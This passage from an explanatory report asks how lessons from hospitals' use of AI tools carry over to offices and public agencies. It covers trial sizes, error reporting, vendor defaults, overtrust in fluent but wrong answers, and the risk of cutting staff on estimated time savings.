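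Horizon's errors became disasters because the Post Office used the system's figures as proof of guilt. A false shortfall would have done little damage if an independent person had checked it against the transaction records before anyone had to pay. Institutions that use AI to flag fraud, cheating or misconduct also choose whether to treat a flag as proof or have someone independent check it against the evidence first.

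### How far other institutions resemble hospitals

Hospitals routinely record deaths, infections and how long patients wait for antibiotics. An office that produces briefings has no similar records, but some public agencies do. A benefits office knows how many claims it decided, how long they took and how many were overturned on appeal. According to the formula used earlier for trials, it could detect a rise in wrong decisions from 5% to 7% by checking about 2,200 decisions made with an AI feature and 2,200 made without one. A large agency makes that many decisions very quickly, so it could run a useful trial faster than most hospitals.

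Hospitals' incident reports miss many errors, but when an AI summary is wrong in an office, someone usually just corrects it quietly or files a helpdesk ticket. The software industry has a well-organised process for reporting security flaws, which led Microsoft to fix the audit log, but that process doesn't cover errors such as a meeting summary that attributes a decision to the wrong person.

A doctor owes a legal duty to each patient and can lose the licence to practise. Lawyers are in a similar position, and courts have disciplined several for filing documents that cited cases invented by AI. Most office workers have no such duty to the people their work affects, so the argument that a professional will review the output is weaker outside medicine and law. Subpostmasters, by contrast, were responsible for the accounts but had no means of checking the software that produced them.

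**Power to configure or refuse.** A hospital like Memorial in Savannah can leave 50 features off, and a government department has comparable power over licences. A small charity or school probably accepts the defaults, because the person who manages its software also does several other jobs. Switching suppliers is hard for everyone. The CMA's *Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026) describes research the CMA commissioned into whether Microsoft's British customers can switch.

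An office error usually does less harm than a wrong dose of gentamicin, and the harm is easier to reverse. Someone can correct a bad slide before the meeting, for example. But a team planning a staff party and a team deciding whether a child is safe at home might use the same summary tool, possibly with the same vendor default settings. The use matters more than the type of institution, so agencies, like hospitals, should sort their uses of AI by how much harm an error could do.

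### What carries over

The clinical finding with the best support elsewhere is that people accept plausible mistakes. In a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Newer models would solve many such problems, but the consultants trusted a fluent answer much as the doctors did when they sent faulty drafts to patients.

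Two other lessons need little adaptation because they don't depend on anything specific to medicine. Copilot's audit log shows that missing output can go unnoticed outside hospitals too. The Excel results, though based on very few people, are a reason to measure finished work as well as satisfaction.

Silent trials carry over only partly to other institutions. They would suit software that flags suspicious benefit claims, provided investigators also examine a random sample of the claims it didn't flag. They are less useful for an assistant that drafts letters, because no later event shows whether a hidden draft was good. An agency would do better to have experienced staff grade a mix of letters, some written with the assistant and some without, and not tell them which are which.

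Hospital figures for overrides and alert fatigue should not be applied to other institutions. A doctor who dismisses 90% of drug warnings works under different pressures from a clerk who ignores suggested replies, and there is no good reason to expect the same rate or danger. There is also little evidence on how often AI office assistants make serious errors in routine use, whether coaching improves how staff respond to them, or whether people lose skill after a year of relying on them.

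An AI feature may be easier to switch off in an office than in a hospital. Without a drafting tool, staff can write letters themselves, as most did until recently, and a day's delay seldom injures anyone. That advantage will shrink if an agency cuts posts based on time savings that its staff only estimated. A saving of 26 minutes a day for each of 1,000 staff would appear to free the time of nearly 60 full-time workers. If the agency cut that many posts and the real saving was half as large, it would be short of almost 30 people and too dependent on the assistant to turn it off easily.
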